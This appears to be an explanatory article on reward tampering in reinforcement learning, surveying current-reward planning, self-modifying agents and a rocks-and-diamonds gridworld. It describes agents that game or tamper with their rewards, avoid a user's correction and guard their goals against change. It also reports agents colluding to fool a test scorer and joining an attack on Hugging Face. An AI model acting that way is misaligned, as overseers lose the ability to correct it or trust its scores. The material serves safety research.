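# Evaluating plans with the current reward model to remove tampering incentives

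## Why a planner can gain by tampering with its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a program computes from information about the world. Because the program runs on a computer and gets its information through sensors, an agent with enough access could raise the number by altering the program or the sensors instead of doing its task. Researchers call this reward tampering.

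One response is to isolate or encrypt the machinery that produces the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) do not expect such defences to hold as agents become more capable. They instead study ways to change what the agent maximizes so that it gains nothing by tampering. In one design, the agent uses its current reward function to score every future it predicts. In another, it scores the states of its internal world model instead of its raw sensor readings. Neither design fixes a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

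### A robot, its model and its reward

A cleaning robot works in a house that is in some *state* S_t at each time step t. The state might consist of the positions of the dirt, the furniture and the robot. The robot takes an *action* A_t, and the house passes to a new state S_{t+1} with probability T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they don't change over time. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards up to some last step m. The state can include more than the house, and for an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest using the state of the entire universe as physics conceives it.

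A *planner* is an agent that predicts the outcomes of possible courses of action, scores them and takes the best. It makes these predictions with its *world model*. The robot doesn't need to know the true transition probabilities because it can learn an estimate of them, but it can only predict what its camera will record if that estimate covers its own sensors as well as the floor.

Real robots seldom observe the full state. A camera gives the robot an observation O_t that omits some things, such as the dirt behind the sofa, so the model becomes a *partially observed* Markov decision process. The robot has to choose its actions based on everything it has observed and done so far, because an earlier image may show something the latest one doesn't. The program that computes the reward often works from the camera image too.

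There are also two reward functions to keep apart. The *intended* reward function is the scoring rule that the designers wanted. The *implemented* reward function is the program or learned model that actually produces the number, and where the designers trained it on data it goes by the name of *reward model*. Let Θ stand for whatever settings fix the implemented function, from a single weight to the parameters of a neural network. The settings can change, because the owner corrects them, or retrains the model, or because the agent gets at them, so they need a time index: Θ_t is the reward function in force at time t. A planner that chooses at step k and maximizes the reward it will receive is then maximizing

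E[ Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) ], with t running from k+1 to m.

The robot's actions can raise the sum in three ways. They can change the state of the world, S_t, as the designers intended. They may also change Θ_t, the other argument of R, and so change the reward function. If the reward function takes observations O_t instead of S_t, the actions can also change the information it receives by altering how the camera image relates to the floor.

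### Four plans for one floor

We can compare the routes with a small numerical example. Suppose the floor has four dirty patches and the robot has four steps left. After each step, the reward function counts the patches that look clean in the camera image and multiplies the count by a weight. The weight is 1 and is stored in a settings file that the robot can access. All predictions are certain, so we don't need to calculate expected values.

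If the robot cleans one patch per step, it collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If it spends its first step raising the weight to 100 and then cleans, it collects 0 + 100 + 200 + 300 = 600 and leaves one patch dirty. If it tapes a picture of a spotless floor over its lens and stops, it collects 4 at every step, 16 in all, and cleans nothing. The robot can also collect 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 without tampering with anything, by sweeping the dirt into the hallway two patches at a time, because the designers forgot to deduct anything for a dirty hallway.

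Now change the objective. The planner still predicts everything that will happen, including edits to the settings file, but it scores every predicted step with Θ_k, the function held at the moment of choice:

E[ Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) ], with t running from k+1 to m.

This is *current-reward planning*, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization. The table gives each plan's score under both objectives. The last column gives its score if, in addition, the function's input is the predicted floor instead of the predicted image.

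| Plan | Function in force at each step | Function held now | Function held now, applied to the predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean one patch per step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Raise the weight, then clean | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Tape a picture over the lens | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Sweep the dirt into the hallway | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Holding the function fixed turns the edit from the best plan into the worst, since it now costs a step and buys nothing. It leaves the taped picture exactly as attractive as before. The last column removes that gain too, but only if the world model keeps track of the dirty floor behind the picture, and a model that predicts camera images alone has no need to. And under both repairs together the robot sweeps the dirt into the hallway. (Under the original objective it could do better than any single trick: tape up the picture, then raise the weight, for 4 + 400 + 400 + 400 =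 1,204.)

Current-reward planning also requires the planner to apply the present reward function to states that exist only in its predictions. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide it, because the agent usually just receives a number after each step and cannot find out what reward another state would have earned.

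### Tampering and plain exploitation

*Reward-function tampering* is the edit to the settings file. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves execute arbitrary code, and an agent that found it could in principle rewrite the score directly. An agent can also change its reward function without tampering, as when a robot drives to its owner for a routine correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore start from the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, now or eventually, and say that the agent tampers if its influence makes one of those conditions fail. Under this definition, avoiding the owner's correction is tampering, and so is influencing the human data that train a reward model, which is called *feedback tampering*. A Markov decision process alone is therefore not enough to identify tampering,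 because someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the user assumed about it.

*Sensor tampering* falsifies the information that the reward function receives. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination and stops driving. The delusion box, a thought experiment about an agent that can write its own observations, is an extreme version. Here too the definition has to allow innocent influence, because a robot that turns its head changes what its camera records. A camera with a picture taped over it still records whatever is in front of the lens, but the picture breaks the relation between the image and the features that matter for the task, here the dirt. The agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range its designers intended.

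Sweeping dirt into the hallway tampers with neither the reward function nor the camera. Both work as built, but the designers mistakenly gave some states a high reward, and the robot finds them. A standard example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. As DeepMind (2020) describes, the best policy became to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where the case first appeared, classifies it as a misspecified reward function. Writers often call all of these behaviours "reward hacking", which hides that they need different remedies. The choice between Θ_t and Θ_k does not affect the last row of the table.

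### Rats and language models

Reward-function tampering is also commonly called "wireheading", a name that comes, by way of science fiction, from experiments on rats. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain, missed the region he was aiming for, and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of a later experiment. Olds withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It received the stimulation halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go there, and it always stopped at that point and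 never went on to the food.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that the strength of the effect in rats depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to get enough. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. These results are less uniform than the popular story, which Everitt and colleagues repeat, that the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

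The maze results matter more here than the pedal counts. Hungry rats that ran a maze for stimulation learned it almost as fast as hungry rats that ran for food. On their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, the stimulation group averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they were running towards an expected reward and not merely reacting to the last one. This falls short of planning with a world model, but it shows the relevant pattern. The signal that normally accompanies food became available without the food, and the rats pursued the signal.

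METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used a shared message board, where they coordinated projects to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The incident is evidence that AI systems will try to fool or tamper with a scoring process, but it doesn't test the designs described here, because these agents were trained language models, not planners that score predicted futures with an explicit reward function.

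### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to show that a design removes an incentive beyond the example of one floor with four patches. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, round nodes are chance events, and diamonds are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow means that one node can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

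The smallest useful diagram has a single chain, decision → X → utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Suppose the system shows political posts. Whether it has a reason to influence opinions depends on how many clicks those same posts would get from a user whose opinions had formed on apolitical ones. If that expected number differs from the expected number for the actual user, control over opinions is worth something to the system. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]. Here U is total utility, pa is the information available to the agent when it decides, and U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X alone responds as though the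 decision had been d.

The paper proves that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two expectations are equal.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if the path exists, which means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, though the actual numbers may not. For example, opinions might have no effect on clicks. Similarly, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the planner gains nothing by editing it, even though the path through it exists. A diagram can therefore show that an instrumental goal is absent, but it cannot show that one is present or rank incentives by strength. Showing that a goal is absent also requires a diagram that includes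 every arrow that exists in the world.

A system can also affect something it has no incentive to control. The recommender's designers can cut the path from opinions to utility by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change what people think, but that change doesn't affect the system's score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes between what an agent would benefit from controlling and what it intends, meaning the outcomes it chose its policy to bring about. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, so the absence of such a path rules out intention as well as incentive.

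For a planner that maximizes received reward, the diagram contains the intended path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, in which the action changes the world and the world determines the reward. It also contains the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, in which the action tampers with the reward function, and, where the reward depends on a camera image, a path through the condition of the camera. Current-reward planning changes only the arrows from the reward function to the rewards, so that every reward the planner counts at step 1 depends on Θ_1. Θ_1 was set before A_1, so the action cannot change it, even if a different Θ_1 would give the planner a higher score.

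One path through Θ_2 remains: A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3. Tomorrow's reward function will govern tomorrow's choice of action, which will change the world that today's planner scores. A planner that accounts for this path no longer gains by inflating its reward, but it may have a reason to keep its reward function from changing at all.

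## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A cleaning robot that edits one weight in a settings file changes a small part of its goal, but an agent with write access to its own source code could replace the whole goal. At every step, it would choose both an action in the world and the function that will score and steer it from then on. Work on such agents mostly uses the term *utility function*, meaning a scoring rule that the agent itself applies to its history of actions and observations. Reward is the special case in which the function returns the last reward received.

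### A machine that proves its rewrites

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, first circulated in 2003, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the environment using an ordinary and probably suboptimal method, such as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and the utility function. When it proves that making a rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

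Leaving the code as it is means continuing the search, which might find something better. So a proof that switching now is better also proves that waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

Because the utility function is among the axioms, the machine evaluates a proposal to change its goal by the consequences for its current goal, just as it would a proposal to speed up a subroutine. Rewriting the utility function to "always return 1" fails this test unless the resulting behaviour scores well under the current one.

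A Gödel machine forgoes every beneficial rewrite that it cannot prove beneficial. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study the self-reference problems that arise when an agent has to reason about its own successors through proofs. The proof requirement also protects the goal only as written. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, note that being a Gödel machine would not stop a reward-maximizing agent from falsifying its own inputs. If the utility function returns observed reward, falsified inputs raise utility.

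### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues for a similar conclusion without requiring proofs. His "drives" are tendencies that appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Suppose an agent has goal G and could change it to H. After the change it would promote H, but it has to decide before the change, when G is its only standard. By that standard, a future spent promoting H is usually worse than one spent promoting G, so the agent keeps G. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption.

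An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. In a later text, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines criminal systems that agree to add law-abiding terms to their utilities to avoid incarceration. Similarly, an agent built to make paperclips might start to give weight to its programmers' welfare if it expected them to switch it off otherwise, because the change would lead to more paperclips. In both examples, others can inspect the agent's goal and react to it, so the rewrite affects the world through their reactions as well as through the agent's later choices. A theorem that agents keep their goals must exclude this possibility or account for it.

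Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent has a utility function to consult, which a standard reinforcement learner lacks. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) recounts Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that such learners will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey's alternative, the *observation-utility maximizer*, applies a utility function to its whole history of interaction and takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent can score the consequences of rewriting its goal as it would those of any other action.

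In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied an agent that can modify its own code. The agent is patterned after AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent, which is optimal in theory but which no computer can run. The environment can read the agent's code but not write to it. Orseau and Ring used a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, to examine whether agents with various goals would modify themselves to their own detriment. As the Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get a larger reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to take any further action except some default. A utility maximizer accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little because it can no longer act.

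The gambit shows that protecting a goal is different from protecting the ability to pursue it. An agent may have good reason to keep its utility function and still give up its capacities, if doing so yields higher utility under that function. Ring and Orseau call agents that can modify themselves in this way mortal, because such an agent can turn itself into something that no longer optimizes its utility function.

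Hibbard calls Omohundro's paper closely reasoned but non-mathematical, and he supplied a proof. His own paper is mainly about utility functions defined over a learned world model, but it also shows that agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so under "some usual assumptions". Two of these assumptions are that an optimal policy exists and that the agent modifies itself only when it has a strict incentive to, so it leaves itself unchanged in a tie. His proposition shows that some optimal policy never modifies the agent. This is not enough for safety, because another policy could score equally well in the agent's calculation and yet modify the agent into something useless.

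### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tried to close this gap. At step t, the agent in their model takes an action a_t and receives a *percept* e_t, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The *history* h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A *belief* ρ gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action, and it never gives any percept probability zero. A *policy* π maps every history to an action. The utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these numbers up over time with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

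u(h_1) + γ u(h_2) + γ² u(h_3) + …

The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Self-modification enters through the actions. Each action has two parts, a_t = (w_t, u_{t+1}), where w_t is what the agent does in the world and u_{t+1} is the utility function that will be in force at the next step. To leave itself alone, the agent chooses u_{t+1} = u_t. In another version of the model the action selects the next policy, π_{t+1}, directly. The two versions are close to equivalent. A new utility function brings a new policy with it, and any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that pays 1 when the latest action is what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. (The agent selects policies by name, for example by program text, and some policies have to go without a name. If every policy could select every other policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.)

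Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning program makes different moves as it learns, but it follows one fixed rule for choosing actions based on its history. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer does modify itself. The model deliberately exaggerates what agents can do by letting them make any modification at any time. If even an agent with this much freedom has no reason to make harmful modifications, an agent with fewer opportunities should have none either.

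The paper's main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and takes the reward it receives as its utility. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command, instead of a move, that sets its utility function to the constant 1.

Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. Let t be the time at which the agent is planning, k the step it is imagining, and h′ the history after action a_k and the next percept. V(h; π) is the value of following policy π from history h, and equals Q(h, π(h)). Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

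Hedonistic: Q(h, a_k) = E[ u_{k+1}(h′) + γ V(h′; π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a_k) = E[ u_t(h′) + γ V(h′; π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a_k) = E[ u_t(h′) + γ V(h′; π_{k+1}) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each imagined step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, even if it installs a different one. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it assumes that the newly installed policy will choose the later actions. Ring and Orseau's value function also accounts for such changes, because its forecast runs whatever code the agent will have by then. Since the ignorant and realistic agents both score plans with their present utility function, they are both current-reward planners. Later work on reward tampering calls them TI-ignoring and TI-considering,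 where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

Suppose γ = 0.9, so that a reward of x per step forever is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. The agent earns 0.6 per step as long as it keeps its goal. If it rewrites the goal to "always 1", all behaviour is equally good by the new goal, and we assume that what the agent does from then on is worth 0 by the old one. We count rewards from the step after the choice, because the agent can take the same world action now in either case.

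| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Keep the goal | Rewrite to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one then in force | Present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Whichever policy it installs | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and the realistic agent keeps its own. The ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting and keeping its goal, so its choice may depend on how its code happens to break ties. If it rewrites the goal, it earns 0 per step as measured by the old goal, although it had predicted 0.6.

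Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, the policy that always installs "always 1" is optimal from every history, because it collects 1 at every step and reaches the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), regardless of what it does in the world. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts which policy will choose its later actions, because it would still score those actions with the rewritten function. After the rewrite, the agent's only remaining goal may be to keep running so that it can keep collecting 1s, which could make it hard to stop. In milder versions of the failure, the agent is indifferent to shutdown.

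An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install after some history. Its forecast uses the present policy in both cases, and neither its belief nor its utility function depends on the modification. The agent could therefore damage its own circuitry without calculating any loss. This can happen even if its world model correctly represents self-modification, because the value calculation does not use that knowledge. Designers who treat agent and environment as separate will typically build an ignorant agent.

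### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

Suppose that the initial policy π_1 is optimal by the realistic value function. The theorem states that at every later step t, and after every sequence of percepts,

Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h)).

Whatever policy the agent has installed by then, the agent's action is as good by the *original* utility function as the action the original policy would have taken.

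The proof is by induction. Assume that the policy in force at step t chooses both its world action and its successor optimally by u_1. Consider a candidate successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. The agent could take the same world action and install π_1 instead, which would do at least as well as the candidate after every percept and strictly better after that one. That percept has positive probability under the agent's belief, so the candidate has strictly lower expected value and an optimal policy doesn't install it. The installed successor therefore also acts optimally, and the same argument applies at the next step.

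This agent gains nothing from the option to rewrite itself, because a single unchanging policy could take the same world actions without the modifications. Everitt and colleagues prove that this policy has the same value as the self-modifying one. They use this result to show that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard had assumed, and that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent.

The theorem covers *all* optimal policies, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute the same decisions faster, but any option that ties with the best one is equally good according to u_1. Hibbard's proposition, by contrast, also holds for ignorant agents, because they too have at least one optimal policy that never modifies anything.

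The guarantee applies only to histories that arise, so an installed policy may contain terrible instructions for situations the agent will never reach. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's inputs. The realistic chess player leaves its utility function alone, but it may still reprogram the chessboard to report wins. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because they measure performance by u_1 and the agent maximizes expected u_1. They assume that u_1 captures what the designers want.

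If u_1 is wrong, goal preservation is a problem because the agent will resist attempts to correct u_1. If designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns more about human values, a realistic agent also has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Many learning methods make the agent explore by trying actions that look worse than the best one known. A realistic agent may remove this exploration because it usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate.

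### What the agent has to know, and what its goal may mention

The theorem requires *modification-independence*, which means that neither the utility function nor the belief may depend on the agent's modifications of itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function that penalizes every rewrite is unnecessary for a realistic agent and could rule out beneficial changes.

This result can fail if the goal refers to the agent's own machinery. If u_1 rewards "a high output from my utility program", the realistic agent, using its present function, values the rewrite to "always 1" at 10 and makes it, just as the hedonistic agent does. Ring and Orseau study a different self-referential goal in their *survival agent*, which gets utility 1 while its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They place it in an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever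 the agent takes a particular action. Once the agent considers this deletion sufficiently likely, it stops exploring and never takes the action again, even if the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless.

For the agent's belief to be modification-independent, what the agent observes must not depend on any changes it has made to its own goal. This excludes the paperclip maker whose programmers might switch it off because of its goal. The assumption is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent, but it is harder to defend if developers can read the agent's code and test the result.

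The realistic agent must also know what its modifications will do. In the formal model it always knows, because the action specifies its successor. Everitt and colleagues see an important next step in replacing this built-in knowledge with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* goes in this direction by proposing agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value.

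The agent will reject a rewrite that offers nothing else if it has even a slight suspicion that its goal would change. In the numerical example, suppose the agent gives probability q to the new function taking over and otherwise expects to carry on as before. Rewriting is then worth 6(1 − q), which is less than 6 whenever q is above zero. But a rewrite might also bring something useful, as a software update does. If the extra benefit is worth b by the present goal, the agent accepts whenever b > 6q. At q = 0.1, it accepts for any benefit above 0.6, which is about what it earns in one ordinary step, even though it forfeits everything it would have earned afterwards if the new function takes over.

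### Small errors in optimization

Real agents don't optimize perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether an agent that is almost optimal is also almost safe, and found that it depends on the type of imperfection. They use the same model, and they treat an agent as an *ε-optimizer* if its choice has an expected discounted value at most ε below the best available. Their bound on how far such an agent can deteriorate is

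E[Q(h, π_t(h))] ≥ E[Q(h, π_1(h))] − min( ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ) ).

The permitted loss ε/γ^{t−1} grows exponentially with t until it reaches the most that any agent could lose.

This follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^{t−1}δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε as measured at step 1 can accept a δ as large as ε/γ^{t−1}. In the example with γ = 0.9 and 0.6 per step, an ε of 0.01 is very small next to the total value of 6. With that tolerance, the agent could still install a policy that works normally for the next 61 steps and then earns nothing forever. The loss is the full 6 when measured after those 61 steps, but only 0.9^61 × 6, or about 0.0097, when the agent makes the choice, which is within tolerance.

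An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself makes each decision anew, with an error of at most ε each time. An agent that can modify itself can commit now to a policy whose faults are far enough in the future to look negligible, and the installed policy need not correct them. The agent has no incentive to make this mistake but, like the ignorant agent, has too little reason to avoid it.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight, since an agent can reach it up to a factor of γ. Their example is a world in which one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, so the result doesn't depend on a complicated environment. The permitted loss grows faster with heavier discounting, increasing by about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and doubling every step at γ = 0.5. Because the bound applies to the average over possible histories, an agent may accept a policy that fails completely after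 a sufficiently rare observation, however small ε is.

With ε = 0 the bound gives back the theorem for realistic agents, by what Tětek and colleagues describe as a considerably simpler proof.

In this model, mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimization. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε at every history, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If its predicted probabilities for the next percept are off by at most ε, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65 for the same numbers. Neither bound grows with time or gets worse when the agent can modify itself. The same is true for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. In all three cases, the agent never installs a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard, so the initial error stays the same.

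The result about utility functions is less reassuring than it may seem, because it requires the error to be small at *every* history. Reward functions often fail by being accurate in most situations but badly wrong in a few, as when a cleaning robot's designers forget to account for the hallway. If the error reaches 0.5 at even one history, the bound becomes 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent could have earned.

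The exponential result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every ε-optimizer will deteriorate this way. Their model puts a fixed limit on each error, whereas a realistic agent might make mostly tiny errors and occasional large ones. The model also gives the agent no explicit knowledge of its own fallibility. Such knowledge might make the agent more reluctant to modify itself, although it could also make errors when reasoning about its fallibility. The deterioration matters only to people who value the distant future more than the agent's discount factor implies. This is probably the usual case, because designers often introduce discounting to make the computation manageable, not because they think next year is unimportant.

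A related and more encouraging inequality in the paper shows that wherever the original policy is still within ε of the best, replacing the current policy with it loses at most ε and may gain much more. This supports keeping a copy of the original program and restoring it from time to time. The model of Tětek and colleagues doesn't allow this, because it leaves out any means for human operators to correct the agent.

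## Rocks and diamonds: planning with the reward function held now

Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021) adds a user who can correct the agent. Its running example is a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves from tile to tile. The agent starts with the wrong reward function and can let the user correct it, avoid the user, or change the function on its own.

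### Three plans on one board

The board holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from a neighbouring tile, and the designers want it to bring diamonds to the goal area. At step t it receives

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter Θ is either +1 or −1. At the start Θ_rock is +1 and Θ_diamond is −1, so the agent earns a point per step for every rock in the goal area and loses a point for every diamond.

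A user tile lies directly below the agent's starting tile. When the agent steps on the user tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Each parameter Θ also has its own tile, and stepping on that tile flips the parameter's sign. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user tile or step on a parameter tile, either of which would count as tampering.

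We can compare three plans with illustrative numbers, leaving out the second rock. A *rock-step* is one rock lying in the goal area for one step, and a *diamond-step* is the same for a diamond. If the agent walks around the user and delivers a rock, it gets 6 rock-steps. The route across the user tile is one step shorter, but the user corrects the agent on the way, and it then delivers the diamond for 7 diamond-steps. If the agent crosses the diamond's parameter tile, each object is worth +1 from then on, and the agent delivers both, for 6 rock-steps and 4 diamond-steps.

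| Plan | Function in force at each step | Function held at the start | Intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the user, deliver a rock | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Cross the user tile, deliver the diamond | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| Flip the diamond parameter, deliver both | 10 | 2 | −2 |

A standard planner adds up the rewards it will receive, using the reward function in force at each step, so it flips the parameter and collects 10. This illustrates Everitt and colleagues' Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

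A TI-considering planner, like the realistic agent of the previous section, foresees that if its reward function changes, it will use the changed function to make later choices. Under its initial function, flipping the parameter is worth only 6 − 4 = 2, because the agent would then deliver a diamond, which that function penalizes. Crossing the user tile is worth −7. The planner therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks. This is the worst of the three plans under the intended function, four points below the standard planner's choice.

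A TI-ignoring planner, like the ignorant agent, expects its current reward function to govern all its later choices. It predicts that it can cross the user tile and then deliver a rock, for 7 rock-steps. The table omits this plan because the agent never completes it. By the planner's forecast, the detour around the user would yield only 6, and going by way of the parameter tile would yield at most 6, since it expects flipping a parameter to leave its later choices unchanged. So the agent takes the direct route, and the user corrects its reward function. At the next step, it plans again with the corrected function and goes for the diamond.

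This success depends on where the user stands, because a TI-ignoring planner has no reason to visit or avoid the user. If the user tile were one step off the shortest route to the rock, the agent would walk past it and deliver rocks until the end.

### How the planners compute their choice

In the pseudo-code below, s_t is the present state, θ_t the present reward function, m the last step and π a policy.

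```
Standard planner
  for each policy π:
    V(π) = E[ R_{t+1} + ... + R_m | s_t, π ]
  follow the policy with the highest V

TI-ignoring planner
  for each policy π:
    V(π) = E[ R(S_{t+1}; θ_t) + ... + R(S_m; θ_t) | s_t, π ]
  follow the policy with the highest V

TI-considering planner
  for k = m-1, m-2, ..., t:
    for each state s_k, reward function θ_k and action a_k:
      Q(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + ... + R(S_m; θ_k)
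                            | s_k, θ_k, a_k, later choices π_{k+1}, π_{k+2}, ... ]
    π_k(s_k, θ_k) = the action with the highest Q
  take the action π_t(s_t, θ_t)
```

All three planners repeat the calculation at every step, so a corrected agent acts on its correction. The standard planner needs a world model that predicts future rewards, the TI-ignoring planner needs one that predicts future states, and the TI-considering planner needs one that predicts both future states and future reward functions.

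The planner also has to predict its later choices, which it does by *backward induction*, solving the last choice first. When only one choice remains, it can find the best action for every combination of state and reward function. It then moves back one step at a time, using the later choices it has already solved, until it reaches the present. On the board, it finds that an agent with the corrected function will deliver the diamond and an agent with the original function will deliver the rock. At the first step, it uses the original function to score the delivery that follows each route. This gives −7 for the route across the user tile and 6 for the detour.

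Backward induction usually saves work by storing the *value* of each later situation and adding it to the next reward. The planner can't reuse those values here, because the later agent values the diamond delivery at +7 and the present agent values it at −7. It can reuse the later choices but has to score their outcomes again. It must also solve the problem for every reward function that might take effect. There are four on this board, but far too many to list if the parameters belong to a neural network. The TI-ignoring planner doesn't have to rescore outcomes or solve the problem for each reward function.

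Everitt and colleagues tested current-reward planning on an earlier version of the board, which borrowed a rule from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The agent could push a word that determined which objects earned reward. The word's starting position rewarded diamonds, as intended, but the board had more rocks than diamonds, so the agent could earn more reward by moving the word and collecting rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. A current-reward agent left the word alone and collected less reward, but did much better at gathering diamonds.

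The current-reward agent in this test learned two value functions instead of planning, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. The current position of the word determined which one it maximized. This works for two possible rules, but nobody could train a value function for every setting of a large reward model. Since the starting rule was correct and the board had no user, the test also couldn't show whether the agent would accept a correction. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) found no practical evaluation of the idea in the earlier papers.

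### Two claims and three assumptions

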